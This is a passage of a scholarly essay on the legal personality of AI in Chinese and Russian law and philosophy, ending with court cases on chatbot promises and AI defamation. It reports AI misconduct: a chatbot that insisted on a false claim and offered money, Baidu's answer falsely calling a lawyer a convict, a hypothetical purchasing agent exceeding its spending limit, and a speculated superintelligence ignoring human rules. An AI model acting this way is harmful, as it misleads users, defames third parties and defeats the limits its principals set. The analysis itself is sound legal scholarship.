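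Other supporters propose specific rules for AI personality. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018), in *On the Fictional Legal Personality of AI*, propose borrowing registration from company law while putting human rights first, so that AI does not become a subject above humans. The Wangs propose a registered "technical person" that needs no minimum property. If it cannot bear full liability itself, its owner or manager pays the rest. They model this partly on the unincorporated organisation, whose founders are also liable for debts it cannot pay. This comparison is better than the one with a company, but an unincorporated organisation such as a partnership normally has some money of its own. If the technical person has none, requiring creditors to claim against it first only delays them.

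Sun Zhanli (2018), in *An Analysis of the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots*, proposes that AI's legal status should change over time. The law would first treat AI as a tool and later apply theories of control. It could grant a fictional personality only to systems that are self-aware and able to express a will. Along the way, a robot might hold a single right, such as copyright, with the benefits in effect passing to the public. This approach avoids deciding now about machines that do not exist, but it requires someone to decide when a machine has become self-aware, and there is no agreed test for that.

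### The strict division of persons and things

Feng's article is the most careful defence of the view that AI can only be an object. Feng follows the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, for whom a "person" in law is a convenient name for a set of rights and duties. To be a legal subject, an entity must pass two tests. The factual test is whether it has a will, meaning that it can know its rights and choose whether to use them, and can know its duties and adjust its behaviour to avoid sanctions. The normative test is whether there is good reason for the law to grant it the status. Slaves passed the factual test, but the legislators of their time refused them the status.

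Companies pass both tests because the law treats their managers' willed acts as the company's own, and incorporation serves people by limiting what the owners can lose.

Feng argues that animals cannot be legal subjects because they understand causes and consequences but not norms. A chimpanzee that is hit for taking another's banana learns that it *cannot* take bananas, but not that it *ought not* to. Feng thinks a robot is in the same position, since "right" and "duty" are to it only differences between zeros and ones. A robot also cannot qualify as a company does, because a company consists of people whose acts are attributed to it, whereas people only make a robot, and its acts are attributed to a human.

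The will test has the same problem as Uvarkin's autonomy test, because some humans who fail it are still legal subjects. Feng's own comparison of a company's managers to the legal representative of a person without capacity also weakens the test. That person is a subject but need not have a will in Feng's sense, and a statute could appoint a representative for a robot too. Feng quotes Kurt Gödel as holding that the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine. This does not support the test either, because Gödel stated it as one of two alternatives, the other being that some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

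The argument about money survives these objections. A robot starts with no property, so Feng considers how its victims could be paid. Feng argues that if the owner, producer or user pays, the robot is their tool; if they set up a fund, the fund is the legal person; and if they buy compulsory insurance, the robot is like an insured car. Feng Jue, a different author, adds in *The Property Basis for Sharing Liability in Self-Driving Car Accidents* that the burden of proof lies with those who want to give smart cars an "instrumental personality", and that they have mostly gone no further than an analogy with companies.

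Feng Jie also rejects any middle status, arguing that an entity either has legal personality or does not, and that only the number of its rights can vary. Conflict of laws, at least, does need a yes-or-no answer. Mei Ao, in *Property Law of Intelligent Robots from the Perspective of Conflict of Laws*, points out that the law governing a person's status traditionally follows the person across borders, whereas a thing is governed by the law of the place where it is. If a Chongqing firm sends a robot to Moscow, Russian law decides who owns it. If the robot were a person, a Russian judge might first have to determine its status under Chinese law. An electronic person created in one country would thus raise the question of its status in countries that had never accepted the idea.

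### "Anti-intellectual"

Liu Yanhong, then at Southeast University in Nanjing, criticized the whole discussion as "anti-intellectual," by which she meant contrary to common sense. Her criticism has three parts.

Her first objection is that the term AI is used too broadly. Articles in leading journals had classed cash machines, mobile banking and the payment service Alipay as AI, although China's first cash machine dates from 1987. Others started from the death of a worker at a German Volkswagen plant in 2015, which she regards as an ordinary industrial accident with an ordinary automatic machine. By that logic, she writes, scholars should have begun studying AI law when the first tractor injured someone.

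She also criticizes the attention given to false problems, above all those about the robot Sophia. She calls Sophia's Saudi citizenship a publicity stunt, granted when women in the country could not yet drive alone, and dismisses articles on whether dismantling the robot would be murder. She asks whether lawyers should also legislate for aliens and Iron Man if they must prepare for machines with minds of their own. She adds that a being more intelligent than humans would be unlikely to accept rules that jurists had drafted for it in advance.

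Finally, she accuses her colleagues of offering policy proposals instead of doctrine. In her view, they leave open whether a developer would need an AI system's consent to change its code, whether anyone could still own the system, and which of countless programs would qualify as legal subjects. She adds that the proposed punishments, such as deleting data or scrapping the machine, are routine in repair shops and cause no suffering to a machine that cannot feel pain.

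*On the Civil Subject Status of AI* (2019), by Shi Guanbin of Hainan University, appeared two months later and can be read as an answer to Liu, though it does not reply directly. Shi finds no legal obstacle to making AI a subject and suggests compulsory insurance as the equivalent of a company's registered capital. Shi sees no urgency either, because existing law can still solve the problems, and would let the choice depend on human interests. Shi nevertheless wants scholars to keep working on the theory so that legislators can draw on it later. Shi's views are closer to Liu's than this paper suggests. *On Copyright Protection for the Creations of Intelligent Robots* seriously compares strong AI to aliens and concludes that relations with it would fall entirely outside existing law.

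Liu's complaint about cash machines was fair, but her account of what AI cannot do is out of date. She wrote that machine poetry merely arranges words from an internal store, and she thought few machines would meet the five criteria for an intelligent entity that she took from the criminal-law scholar Gabriel Hallevy: communication, knowledge of itself, knowledge of the world, pursuit of goals and creativity. Current systems converse, plan towards goals over many steps and produce results that surprise their makers, so self-knowledge is now the criterion most open to dispute. Hallevy himself, as Feng Jie reports, argues that the law can punish robots much as it punishes companies. Liu's questions about consent and ownership apply however capable the machine is, and supporters of treating AI as a legal subject have not yet answered them.

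### Virtual digital humans

A newer version of the debate concerns virtual digital humans, the animated figures that present news, sell goods on livestreams and perform as pop idols. According to Meta-Guide, a 2024 proposal by Xiong Jinguang and Jia Jun of Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics sorts these figures by what drives them. Some are copies of a real person, others get their movement and voice from a hidden performer, and the rest run on AI alone.

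Of these figures, only those that run on AI raise the problem of legal status. If a copy of a celebrity makes a promise or insults someone, the celebrity is already a legal subject, so most questions have an ordinary answer. A hidden performer is also a legal subject.

Xiong and Jia would change the status of virtual digital humans from legal object to quasi-subject, and later grant them full personality as "special civil subjects", which would require amending Article 2 of the Civil Code. Sun Kai and Bao Haiyue, of a Shanghai district court, would instead keep them as objects while AI remains weak, calling them "things of special significance". The law firm AllBright classes them as online virtual property.

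Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024) argue in *The discussion on the denial of civil subject qualification of artificial intelligence* that AI in general lacks the individuality of a civil subject because people can copy a program. This creates a practical difficulty for the graduated path. If one virtual presenter appears on four hundred livestreams at once, there could be one special civil subject or four hundred. Registration could settle the number, but a buyer would still need to know which subject made the promise, and the shop that ran the stream is much easier to identify.

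In a 2023 dispute over videos of a virtual figure called Ada, the Hangzhou Internet Court took the conventional view, holding that Ada was neither a legal subject nor a performer or author. It recognised Ada's human operator as the performer and held that copyright and the related rights belonged to the company that had created her. The same court has since refused to treat a chatbot's promise of compensation as binding. On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for digital-human services that would require labelling and limit what companies may offer minors. The rules would regulate the figures through the companies that provide them and would not create a new kind of civil subject.

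### From the status of AI to the acts of agents

Generative AI gave supporters new arguments. *Rethinking on Establishing the Legal Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), one of the strongest recent defences, bases its case on the understanding, interactivity and scale of models that are moving towards general intelligence. It proposes using a legal fiction to treat AI agents as persons of limited civil capacity, like children aged eight and over, and placing them under a guardian's supervision.

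Treating an AI agent like a child with a guardian is an improvement on the electronic person, because the law already has rules on what a child may do alone and who pays for damage the child causes. But an AI agent, unlike some children, would normally have no assets, so its guardian would pay for everything. The law would therefore still have to settle whether the guardian should be the user or the provider. *Further Exploration of Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence Legal Fiction* proposes a fuller design that also places the AI under a supervisor, with rules for creating and ending AI subjects and for their property, supervision and liability.

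Xie, in *A Research on The Subjective Eligibility of Generative Artificial Intelligence Copyrights*, is less cautious and argues that AI has free will because it can choose its own steps towards a goal. Xie proposes giving each system a special account to pay damages. Xie's evidence that AI is already held liable in practice is poor. Xie reads the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI as partly recognising the liability of AI itself, but the Measures place their duties on providers. Xie also writes that in the United States a driverless system was held fully responsible for a pedestrian's death. In the best-known case of this kind, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the human safety driver.

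Recent opponents of legal subject status for AI rely less on what machines cannot do. In *Ontology Analysis on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025) criticize both sides for weighing practical functions and turn instead to the history of the ideas of subject and person. They conclude that humanism rules out dignity and responsibility for AI. Their argument is sturdier than Liu's because better models cannot refute it. But it will persuade few who do not already hold that only humans can have dignity, and it has little force against a purely technical personality like Yuan's, which claims no dignity for the machine.

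Official texts have consistently placed responsibility on people. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) state that humans are the ultimate *zeren zhuti*, or responsible subjects, and that people may stop an AI system at any time. The norms are not law, but they resolve the 2017 plan's ambiguity in favour of its second reading. Meta-Guide found no formal proposal from parliament, the State Council or any ministry to make virtual digital humans civil subjects, and no official draft is known that would do so for AI in general. The unofficial 2024 scholars' draft, in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), sets out to protect the rights of "individuals and organizations". China was still preparing to draft an official AI law in June 2026, according to *China's AI Legislation* (2026), an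 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of September 2026 create no new law, so they could not fill the gap.

Some scholars have moved in the same direction. Mei Xiaying, who has also written on degrees of personality for AI, now bases AI law on the regulation of deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines. In *The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025), Mei argues that the time is not yet fully right for a single AI statute. Journals kept publishing articles for and against AI personality in 2024 and 2025. The practical question for courts and regulators is to whom an AI agent's acts should be attributed.

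The question of whether AI can be a legal subject will come up often. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the "AI+" Initiative* (2025) set a target of more than 70% uptake for smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In 2018, Guo anticipated the typical dispute with the example of a care robot that notices its patient is running out of supplies and orders good but expensive ones, at a price the patient thinks is too high. Guo writes that if the robot is an object, the patient is bound by the purchase, but if it is an electronic person, it acts as the patient's representative and the rules on representation apply.

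Those rules would help the patient only by shifting the loss to the shop. Under Article 171 of the Civil Code, a purchase beyond the representative's authority does not bind the patient unless he approves it, and a seller who acted in good faith may claim against the representative. Here the representative is a robot with no money. A court that treats the robot as an object can ask more useful questions: what spending limit the patient set, whether the provider designed the robot to stay within it, and what the shop could have known.

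## Philosophical accounts of machine agency in Russia and China

Philosophers in Russia and China have asked what a robot would need to count as acting. Some look for consciousness or self-reflection, and others for participation in social life or a place in a network of relations. Courts can decide who pays for a care robot's purchases without deciding whether the robot wanted anything. In Russia, the philosophical debate is about fifty years older than the legal one.

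### Ilyenkov against the thinking machine

Soviet scientists pursued much of what Americans called artificial intelligence under the name of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ideologists at first attacked the field, but the Communist Party endorsed it in 1961, and philosophers then argued over whose philosophy it supported. In the booklet *Theory of Knowledge and Cybernetics*, published in Kyiv, Kopnin (1964) set out to reclaim cybernetics from "idealists" who were using its popularity against Marxism.

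Evald Ilyenkov, a Marxist often at odds with official Marxism, thought cyberneticians expected a model of the brain to think because they mistakenly supposed that the brain does the thinking. Rezaev and Tregubova (2024), in *Philosophy of Social Intercourse and Artificial Intelligence*, trace his argument to an article he wrote with two psychologists in 1966. He argued that a human being thinks, with the help of a brain, and becomes able to do so only by growing up among other people and learning to meet their demands. Anyone who wanted a machine to think would therefore have to build a whole society of machines. According to Chukhrov, in *The philosophical disability of reason*, that society would also have to be independent of the human one.

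Ilyenkov's theory of the person uses the same idea. *On the Soul* (Jacobs, 2025) summarises the theory as the view that nobody is born with fixed inner qualities, and that experience and social activity form both body and mind. Ilyenkov found his best evidence at a boarding school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow. One pupil, Alexander Suvorov, later graduated from Moscow University and took a doctorate in psychology. When a student asked how his mind could have developed without sight or hearing, Suvorov answered that he and his classmates saw and heard with the eyes of their friends and of all humankind. The case proves less than Ilyenkov hoped, because Suvorov lost his sight at about three and his hearing at about nine, and so had learned to speak in the ordinary way.

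Ilyenkov also argued that a computer runs on formal logic and breaks down when it encounters a contradiction, whereas people think by working through contradictions. In his satire *The Mystery of the Black Box* (1968), an artificial ear learns to hear everything on Earth but is under orders to keep improving. The machines set up a Black Box to swallow every such contradiction, and eventually cut off their inventor's head for thinking too much.

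This argument does not fit current systems well. A language model does not work by formal deduction, and contradictory input rarely stops it. It is more likely to assert both sides without detecting the contradiction. Ilyenkov could reply that overlooking a contradiction is different from thinking it through, but he would then need a way to tell from the machine's answers which of the two it had done. General-purpose models also undermine his claim that machines perform only narrow, specialised functions.

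Ilyenkov's social argument has lasted better. Language models learn from a large record of human activity, and their developers train them to respect some human norms. A follower of Ilyenkov can reply that a model learns from the results of a shared life without taking part in it, since it has never worked for a living or had to face someone it let down. Present systems therefore fail his test, though by less than the computers of 1966 did, and he never said how much participation would be enough.

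Ilyenkov held that consciousness belongs from the start to relations between people, and that the brain is only an organ that consciousness uses. Chukhrov describes how two defenders of cybernetics, Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul, used this premise against him in a 1979 book. They argued that if society produces consciousness, a system able to regulate and model social processes could model consciousness too. Ilyenkov's position does not explain why a machine could never enter relations between people.

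His interest in the question was political. He thought capitalism had already turned people into parts of a machine by confining each of them to a narrow task, and that the fear of intelligent machines was a distorted reflection of this. He saw the urgent job as making living people wiser than the machinery that had escaped their control. The civil-law scholar Sukhanov starts from a very different position but also suspects that talk of machine persons can hide the interests of the people who own the machines.

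### Dubrovsky, Lektorsky and the "technosubject"

Ilyenkov's main opponent, David Dubrovsky, made consciousness the criterion. He held that every experience is information carried by a process in the brain. The same information can have different physical carriers, as a melody can exist on paper or on a disc, so in principle a machine with the right organisation could have experiences too. His view leaves machine consciousness an open scientific question, which good performance alone does not answer.

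Ilyenkov attacked this in *The Problem of the Ideal* (1979), an essay published after his death. He held that meanings and values do not exist inside individual heads. A banknote's worth, for example, exists in what people regularly do with banknotes, not in the paper, and it does not vanish when one owner forgets about it. Rezaev and Tregubova think the two men could not settle their quarrel because they disagreed about what a human being is.

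A company exists in much the same way as a banknote's value. Ilyenkov's theory would therefore have allowed him to deny that a machine thinks while accepting that a parliament could register it as a legal person. He did not discuss this possibility, but it shows that a theory of thought can leave the question of legal personality largely open.

Vladislav Lektorsky, who worked in the same department as Ilyenkov at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, also holds that a self develops through activity and communication with others. On that view, an AI system that takes no part in human life as one person among others is not a subject, though it may change how human subjects think. In 2022 he edited *Man and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a collective volume from a law publisher. Lepsky's (2023) review in the Russian Academy of Sciences' journal lists both "subjecthood" and "legal personality"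 as keywords. Sushchin (2024), in another review, adds "extended personality", the idea that tools can become part of the person who uses them. Taken literally, this would make an AI assistant's acts the user's own, which would benefit the provider even though it may have had far more control over what the assistant did.

Some newer Russian work is more open to treating machines as subjects. Budanov (2024), in *The Technosubject and Anthroposocial Problems of Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, writes that AI increasingly acts as a subject of communication and decision-making and is overtaking humans in almost every competence. He judges whether a system is a subject by the role it plays in practice. Nedyak (2025), in *Is Dialogue with a Technosubject Possible?*, stays closer to Dubrovsky's question and draws functional signs of consciousness from neuroscience, such as a "global workspace",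 which makes information available to many processes at once, and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Engineers can look for these signs in an AI system's design, but Ilyenkov's and Dubrovsky's successors still dispute whether a system that has them also has experiences.

### Self-awareness in Zhao Tingyang and the Fudan report

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is best known for reviving the classical idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", as a model of world order. He also argues that coexistence comes before existence, meaning that nothing is what it is apart from its relations to others. But in *How Is Self-Consciousness Possible for Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) he judges machines by an individual capacity, the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. He thinks the danger of AI lies more in self-awareness than in skill, and he connects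 self-awareness with a language rich enough to describe and question itself. He considers even a clever machine a tool if it only follows rules. If it could question them, it would be a new subject, which he doubts humans should want to create.

His wider theory of history has also entered the Chinese debate on AI. He calls an event "ontological" if it gives human life and thought a new starting point, and in 2023 he narrowed this to events powerful enough to change the structure of a civilisation. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) apply the term to AI in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence*, a Fudan University report for the World AI Conference in July. The term describes AI's effect on human life, not whether AI acts, and would presumably also apply to the invention of farming.

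Yang and colleagues redefine superintelligence as a machine with first-person experience and self-awareness that can preserve itself and act on its own. A system could therefore outperform people at every task and still not be superintelligent in their sense. They judge present AI to fall well short of this definition. They discuss the case of Jonathan Gavalas, an American who died by suicide in 2025 after becoming attached to Google's chatbot Gemini, and whose father then sued the company. They describe the relationship as dangerously unequal, between a person with emotional needs and an algorithm that has neither consciousness nor the capacity for responsibility.

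One proposed remedy is a contract between humans and machines. It draws on the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that people who share a relationship can blame one another for violating it. The contract would let the public blame an AI system together with the investors, developers and deployers behind it. When norms conflict, as when saving a life means breaking down a door, the system would have to flag the conflict, stop and pass the case to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's ruling would become a new rule for the system.

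The system would detect such conflicts by measuring how much worse it predicts the next piece of text than a reference model does. This is a doubtful measure of moral difficulty, because it might flag an unusual dialect and miss a familiar kind of injustice expressed in ordinary words.

Yang and colleagues' plan for superintelligence is much bolder. Whenever the contract was revised, a superintelligence would have one vote, equal to that of a person who had refused every technical enhancement. They argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a superintelligence stronger than humanity would have no reason to obey. But if humans are too weak to enforce a command, they are also too weak to enforce a contract, and a superintelligence could ignore a result it disliked. Counting votes would also be difficult, since one system can run as thousands of copies. It is also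 unclear how a machine's vote fits with the final say that Yang and colleagues reserve for humans, unless the committee governs only systems that are not self-aware.

### What Confucian roles would ask of a machine

In the *Analects*, Confucius tells a duke that government consists in the ruler being a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. The American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont built an ethics of roles on passages like this. On their reading, no separate individual exists before taking on roles. A woman is her parents' daughter, her students' teacher and her neighbours' neighbour, and becomes a person by living these relations well.

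If relations make persons, a machine could seemingly be one, but it would have to fill a role in the Confucian sense, which takes more than performing the role's tasks. A robot that keeps an old man company every day stands in a relation to him, and on this view its circuits should not matter. But Confucius complains elsewhere in the *Analects* that people call it filial to feed their parents, though they also feed their dogs and horses, and asks what the difference is without reverence. A care robot that serves dinner on time has at most met the standard he found inadequate. His later follower Mencius held that someone without a heart of compassion is not human. Present AI systems can express reverence and compassion in words, so a Confucian still has to ask, as Dubrovsky would, whether there is anything behind the words.

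Confucian thought can also support giving machines roles without making them persons. In *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?* (2023), Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler suggest avoiding talk of robot rights and treating robots as participants in rites, with duties that fit their place in a common activity. A robot in this role has little in common with an electronic person that owns property and goes to court.

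### Did the philosophers shape the law?

Philosophers and lawyers in both countries mostly reach the same conclusion about present systems, but this is weak evidence that the philosophers influenced the lawyers, because many different arguments support that conclusion. Lawyers who opposed legal personality for AI drew instead on Kant and Kelsen, and those who supported it drew on company law and Roman slavery. Ilyenkov would have been useful to the Russian opponents, because he explains why a machine lacks thought without appealing to a mysterious inner will, but the leading arguments on property and will do not depend on him.

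Philosophers and lawyers have had some contact. Lektorsky's volume addressed lawyers, and the Fudan team's advisers include Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, whom the team credits with raising the problem of who is liable when several AI systems jointly cause harm. In that case, a lawyer advised philosophers. Evidence of influence in the other direction is limited to the philosophical vocabulary in official ethics documents, such as the Chinese norms of 2021, which call humans the ultimate responsible subjects.

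That shared vocabulary can mislead because both *zhuti* and *sub"ekt* can mean either a legal subject or simply whoever acts. Yang and colleagues write in their summary that AI is beginning to reshape production as a new *zhuti*, but later deny that it is one in the legal or ethical sense. Similarly, Budanov's term "subject of communication" does not by itself imply legal personhood.

### Testing the cultural explanation

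Commentators often suggest that Confucian or collectivist societies more readily accept machines as persons, because they define people by their place in a group and care less about a unique inner self. If so, one would expect Chinese supporters of AI personality to argue from roles and relations. One would also expect Chinese and Russian courts and lawmakers to be more willing than Western ones to let machines hold rights, since both countries have strong collectivist traditions.

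The law gives little support to these predictions. The main Chinese proposals rely on company law, practical need or the abilities of machines. Even the guardianship proposal borrows from the Civil Code, and Anisimov suggests something similar in Russia. The Hangzhou court ruled against machine personality in the Ada case, and neither country's civil code allows for it. The best-known official discussion of electronic persons took place in the European Parliament in 2017. The relational argument for robots is not peculiarly Asian either, since the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh made it in *Robot Rights?* (2010).

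The Fudan report also fits poorly with the cultural explanation. Its advisers include two specialists in Confucian ethics, yet Yang and colleagues build their contract mainly from Hobbes and Scanlon and take their theory of shared space from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. The Chinese classics they use are the *Book of Changes* and the work of Han Feizi, a Legalist who favoured strict rule by law. They use Han Feizi's story of a physician whose patient ignores a spreading illness as a model for responding to risks early, before only the harshest measures remain, and not to address whether machines are persons.

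Their list of AI laws and principles from around the world can be used for a rougher test. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam, which all have a Confucian heritage, put people at the centre of their texts, as the European Union does. These texts are weak evidence, since governments copy such phrases from one another and a "human-centred" approach does not by itself rule out legal personality for machines.

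Collectivism also cannot be the only cause, because it can support either conclusion about machine agency. Ilyenkov was a firm collectivist, and he denied that machines could think because he held that thought belongs to a community. A relational theory therefore needs a further rule about who can belong to the community.

Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that statutes are poor evidence of cultural attitudes. Both countries' codes follow continental European models, so a Chinese judgment may reflect German legal concepts more than Chinese attitudes. Culture might instead affect how people treat the machines they live with. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues provide some evidence for this, finding that Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it.

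This reply is reasonable, but making it means giving up the claim about law, at least for now. Someone can also want a warm relationship with a chatbot and think that its maker should pay when it does harm. Defenders of the legal claim would have to show that such attitudes eventually change doctrine. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are difficult to use as comparisons because their codes also follow the European model.

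## Whether an AI system can make a promise

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, and the chatbot described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. Liang then pasted in the admissions information from the college's website, and the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

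*China's First Tort Suit over a Generative AI "Hallucination"* (Song and Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account of the ruling. The judgment was not public in February 2026 (CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, 2026), so commentators have mostly worked from the court's summary.

If the promise bound the company that ran the chatbot, Liang could win by showing only that the information was wrong, and the chatbot's last messages included an admission that it was. If the promise did not bind the company, he had to bring an ordinary claim for wrongful harm and prove that he had lost something.

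### Whose promise it was

The court began with the rule that only a civil subject can make a declaration of intent. An AI system is not one, so it cannot promise anything on its own account. That follows directly from the Civil Code, but it does not dispose of the claim. A letter is not a civil subject either, and a promise written in a letter binds whoever sent it. The court therefore also asked whether the promise was the company's, and gave four reasons why it was not:

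- Because the AI is not a civil subject, it cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying an intention of its own.
- Neither ordinary social understanding nor trading practice gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated "promise".
- Nothing showed that the company had ever told the outside world it would accept being bound by what the model generated.

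The point about messengers and agents is true of every machine, so it cannot justify the result by itself. If it could, nobody would have to honour a ticket from a ticket machine. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comment Song and Wu print, nevertheless writes that the question depends entirely on whether AI is an independent civil subject. It is better to treat the other three reasons as decisive, because they concern what the company did and what a user could reasonably believe, and so could lead to a different result in another case.

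Reliance is the most debatable of them, because people do believe chatbots. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a security guard to whom an AI system offered a 100,000-yuan contract for his poetry, with a signing date. The contract never materialised. But in Liang's case the court asked whether such a belief was reasonable. Liang had accepted a user agreement, and the screen carried a notice about unreliable content. He was also already disputing the chatbot's accuracy when it made him the offer, which makes it hard for him to claim that he trusted the offer.

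### No fault and no proven loss

That left the claim for wrongful harm. Liang would have been better off if the chatbot's answer had counted as a defective product, since a producer is liable without fault. The court held that generative AI is a service because it has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard for inspection, its text is not normally very dangerous, and the provider cannot adequately foresee or control what it will generate. As a matter of policy, the court added that strict liability might hold back the industry. It therefore applied the ordinary fault rule.

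The argument from lack of control is odd, because Russian law makes the keeper of a "source of increased danger" strictly liable for activities that humans cannot fully control. The Hangzhou court's answer has to rest on its other point, that wrong text is usually harmless. This is plausible for a college prospectus but much less so for a drug dose. According to CTILS, the court recognised this difference and said that providers must meet higher technical standards in health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

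The court set out three duties to decide whether the company was at fault. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, tell users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and use the techniques that are usual in the industry to make answers more accurate. Cheng explains that the duty on prohibited content is a duty of result, so one illegal output is enough to show fault, whereas the duty on accuracy requires only reasonable effort. The court found that the company was not at fault. It had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers.

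Liang also failed to prove harm. He said he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and suing, but he offered no evidence, and the court found that the false information had not influenced his decision about applying. The ruling is therefore a weak guide to how a court would treat a user who did lose a place or money by believing an answer. A Chinese trial court's judgment does not bind other courts, although Sixth Tone describes this one as establishing a precedent.

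### The lawyer and the explosion

In the other well-known Chinese case, the provider lost. In September 2024, Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his own name on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Baidu's "AI answer" feature falsely reported that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes beside the claim. *"AI Answer" Wrongly Said Lawyer Was "Sentenced to Three Years"* (2026), a Red Star News report on NetEase, explains that the answer linked to a criminal judgment against another man with the same name, whose crime the system had attributed to Li.

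Baidu argued that the model had a limited ability to tell namesakes apart, that the company could not have foreseen the result, and that the law should treat a technology provider as neutral. It also blamed the query, "how many years did lawyer Li Xiaoliang get". Li replied that he had not thought of the search himself but had clicked on a phrase Baidu suggested.

A district court in Nanjing found that Baidu had damaged Li's reputation, and the city's intermediate court upheld the decision. The judges reasoned that the photograph made it clear the text was about Li, that the words were plainly damaging, and that Baidu was at fault because its own system had processed and combined the text and the picture. They did not hold Baidu liable for the search suggestions, although some mentioned Li's release from prison.

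Li had asked for an apology displayed on Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for distress. Legal Daily's *Public Opinion on the "First Large-Model Defamation Case"* (2026) reports that the courts ordered only a written apology, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps. Baidu did not apologise until Li had the judgment enforced, and it has applied for a retrial. In September 2026, a Red Star News reporter asked Baidu's chatbot who the lawyer Li Xiaoliang was. It returned no information, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Li complains that this also affects people who share his name.

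The two cases differ in several ways. Li had a concrete injury to his reputation, which the Civil Code protects as a personality right, while Liang alleged a purely financial loss and could not prove it. An on-screen warning may make a user more careful, but it does little for a third person whom the answer defames, since he never agreed to anything. A company can also check in advance for errors such as a false criminal record. Xu Minchuan, of Southeast University, argues in Legal Daily that Baidu could have guarded against such high-risk content and that the technology's unpredictability does not excuse the company.

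The courts differ on how much the provider's limited foresight matters. The Hangzhou court counted it in the provider's favour, while the Nanjing courts considered it only in deciding the remedy, not liability. The difference makes sense if attributing a promise to a company is distinct from attributing a defamatory statement to it. A promise binds a company because the company meant to be bound or led others to think it did. A defamatory statement does damage whether or not anyone meant it, so a court can hold the company responsible for the words without treating them as its declaration of intent.

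Scholars have proposed different solutions for cases like Li's. Xu Wei (2025), in *On Damages for Torts by Generative AI Service Providers*, argues that the provider is merely negligent and that damages should be low, partly because few people see any one answer. Xu also considers apologies unsuitable and would have providers send a correction to the users who saw the false text. The Nanjing courts agreed that damages should be low but ordered an apology. A correction would have been more useful to Li, since a letter to him does not reach anyone who read that he was a criminal. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, would presume fault whenever the defendant infringes as a processor of personal information, so a company in Baidu's position might have to prove that it took care.

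Since September 2026, the Supreme People's Court's Opinions have offered victims another route. People's Court Daily's *Putting People First, AI for Good* (2026) says a provider is liable if its system generates content that violates someone's reputation or privacy and it fails to stop this promptly after the victim gives notice. Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter on 27 September 2024, but the answer about the explosion is dated 30 September. In a case like his, a company could argue that nobody had yet notified it of that particular answer. Courts may reject this argument, because *Technology Is Not an "Exemption Card"* (2026), the drafting history on the Supreme People's Court's website, says they can still hold a provider liable when it ignores an obvious infringement.

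### When a machine's words bind its operator

The question is simpler when a person adopts a machine's words as her own. *"AI-Generated" Is No Excuse* (Beijing Internet Court, 2026) describes a defendant who had a chatbot write a video script about a livestream host's death and then recorded it. The script claimed that the host's agency had pressed him to keep working against medical advice. The defendant argued that the AI had written it from published reports. The court ordered an apology and some compensation because whoever publishes such a text has to check it. By the same reasoning, a manager who has an AI system draft an offer and then sends it has made the offer.

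Since 2019, China has had a rule that covers cases where nobody reads the text before it goes out. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, when a party uses an automated information system to make or perform a contract, the system's actions have legal effect for that party. The rule was written for online shops and booking sites, and it does not require the system to be a person, an agent or a messenger.

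If a shop lets a sales bot quote prices and take orders, three of the Hangzhou court's four reasons are reversed: the shop is using the bot to express its own intention, customers have good reason to rely on it, and by having it serve them, the shop has shown that it accepts the results. If the bot sells a 5,000-yuan phone for 5 yuan, the shop can still ask a court to revoke the sale for serious misunderstanding under Article 147 of the Civil Code.

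The difficult statements are in between. Suppose the same bot tells a customer that he has sixty days to return the phone, when the shop allows seven. The bot's job includes answering such questions, the answer is believable, and the customer may buy because of it. It would be hard to call his reliance on it unreasonable, even with a small-print notice that AI answers may contain errors. In a fairly similar case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistaken advice on fares.

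The problem also arises when AI agents buy things. Suppose a bookshop owner tells an agent to reorder printer paper for no more than 300 yuan, and it orders 4,000 yuan's worth. The supplier sees only a valid order from the bookshop's account.

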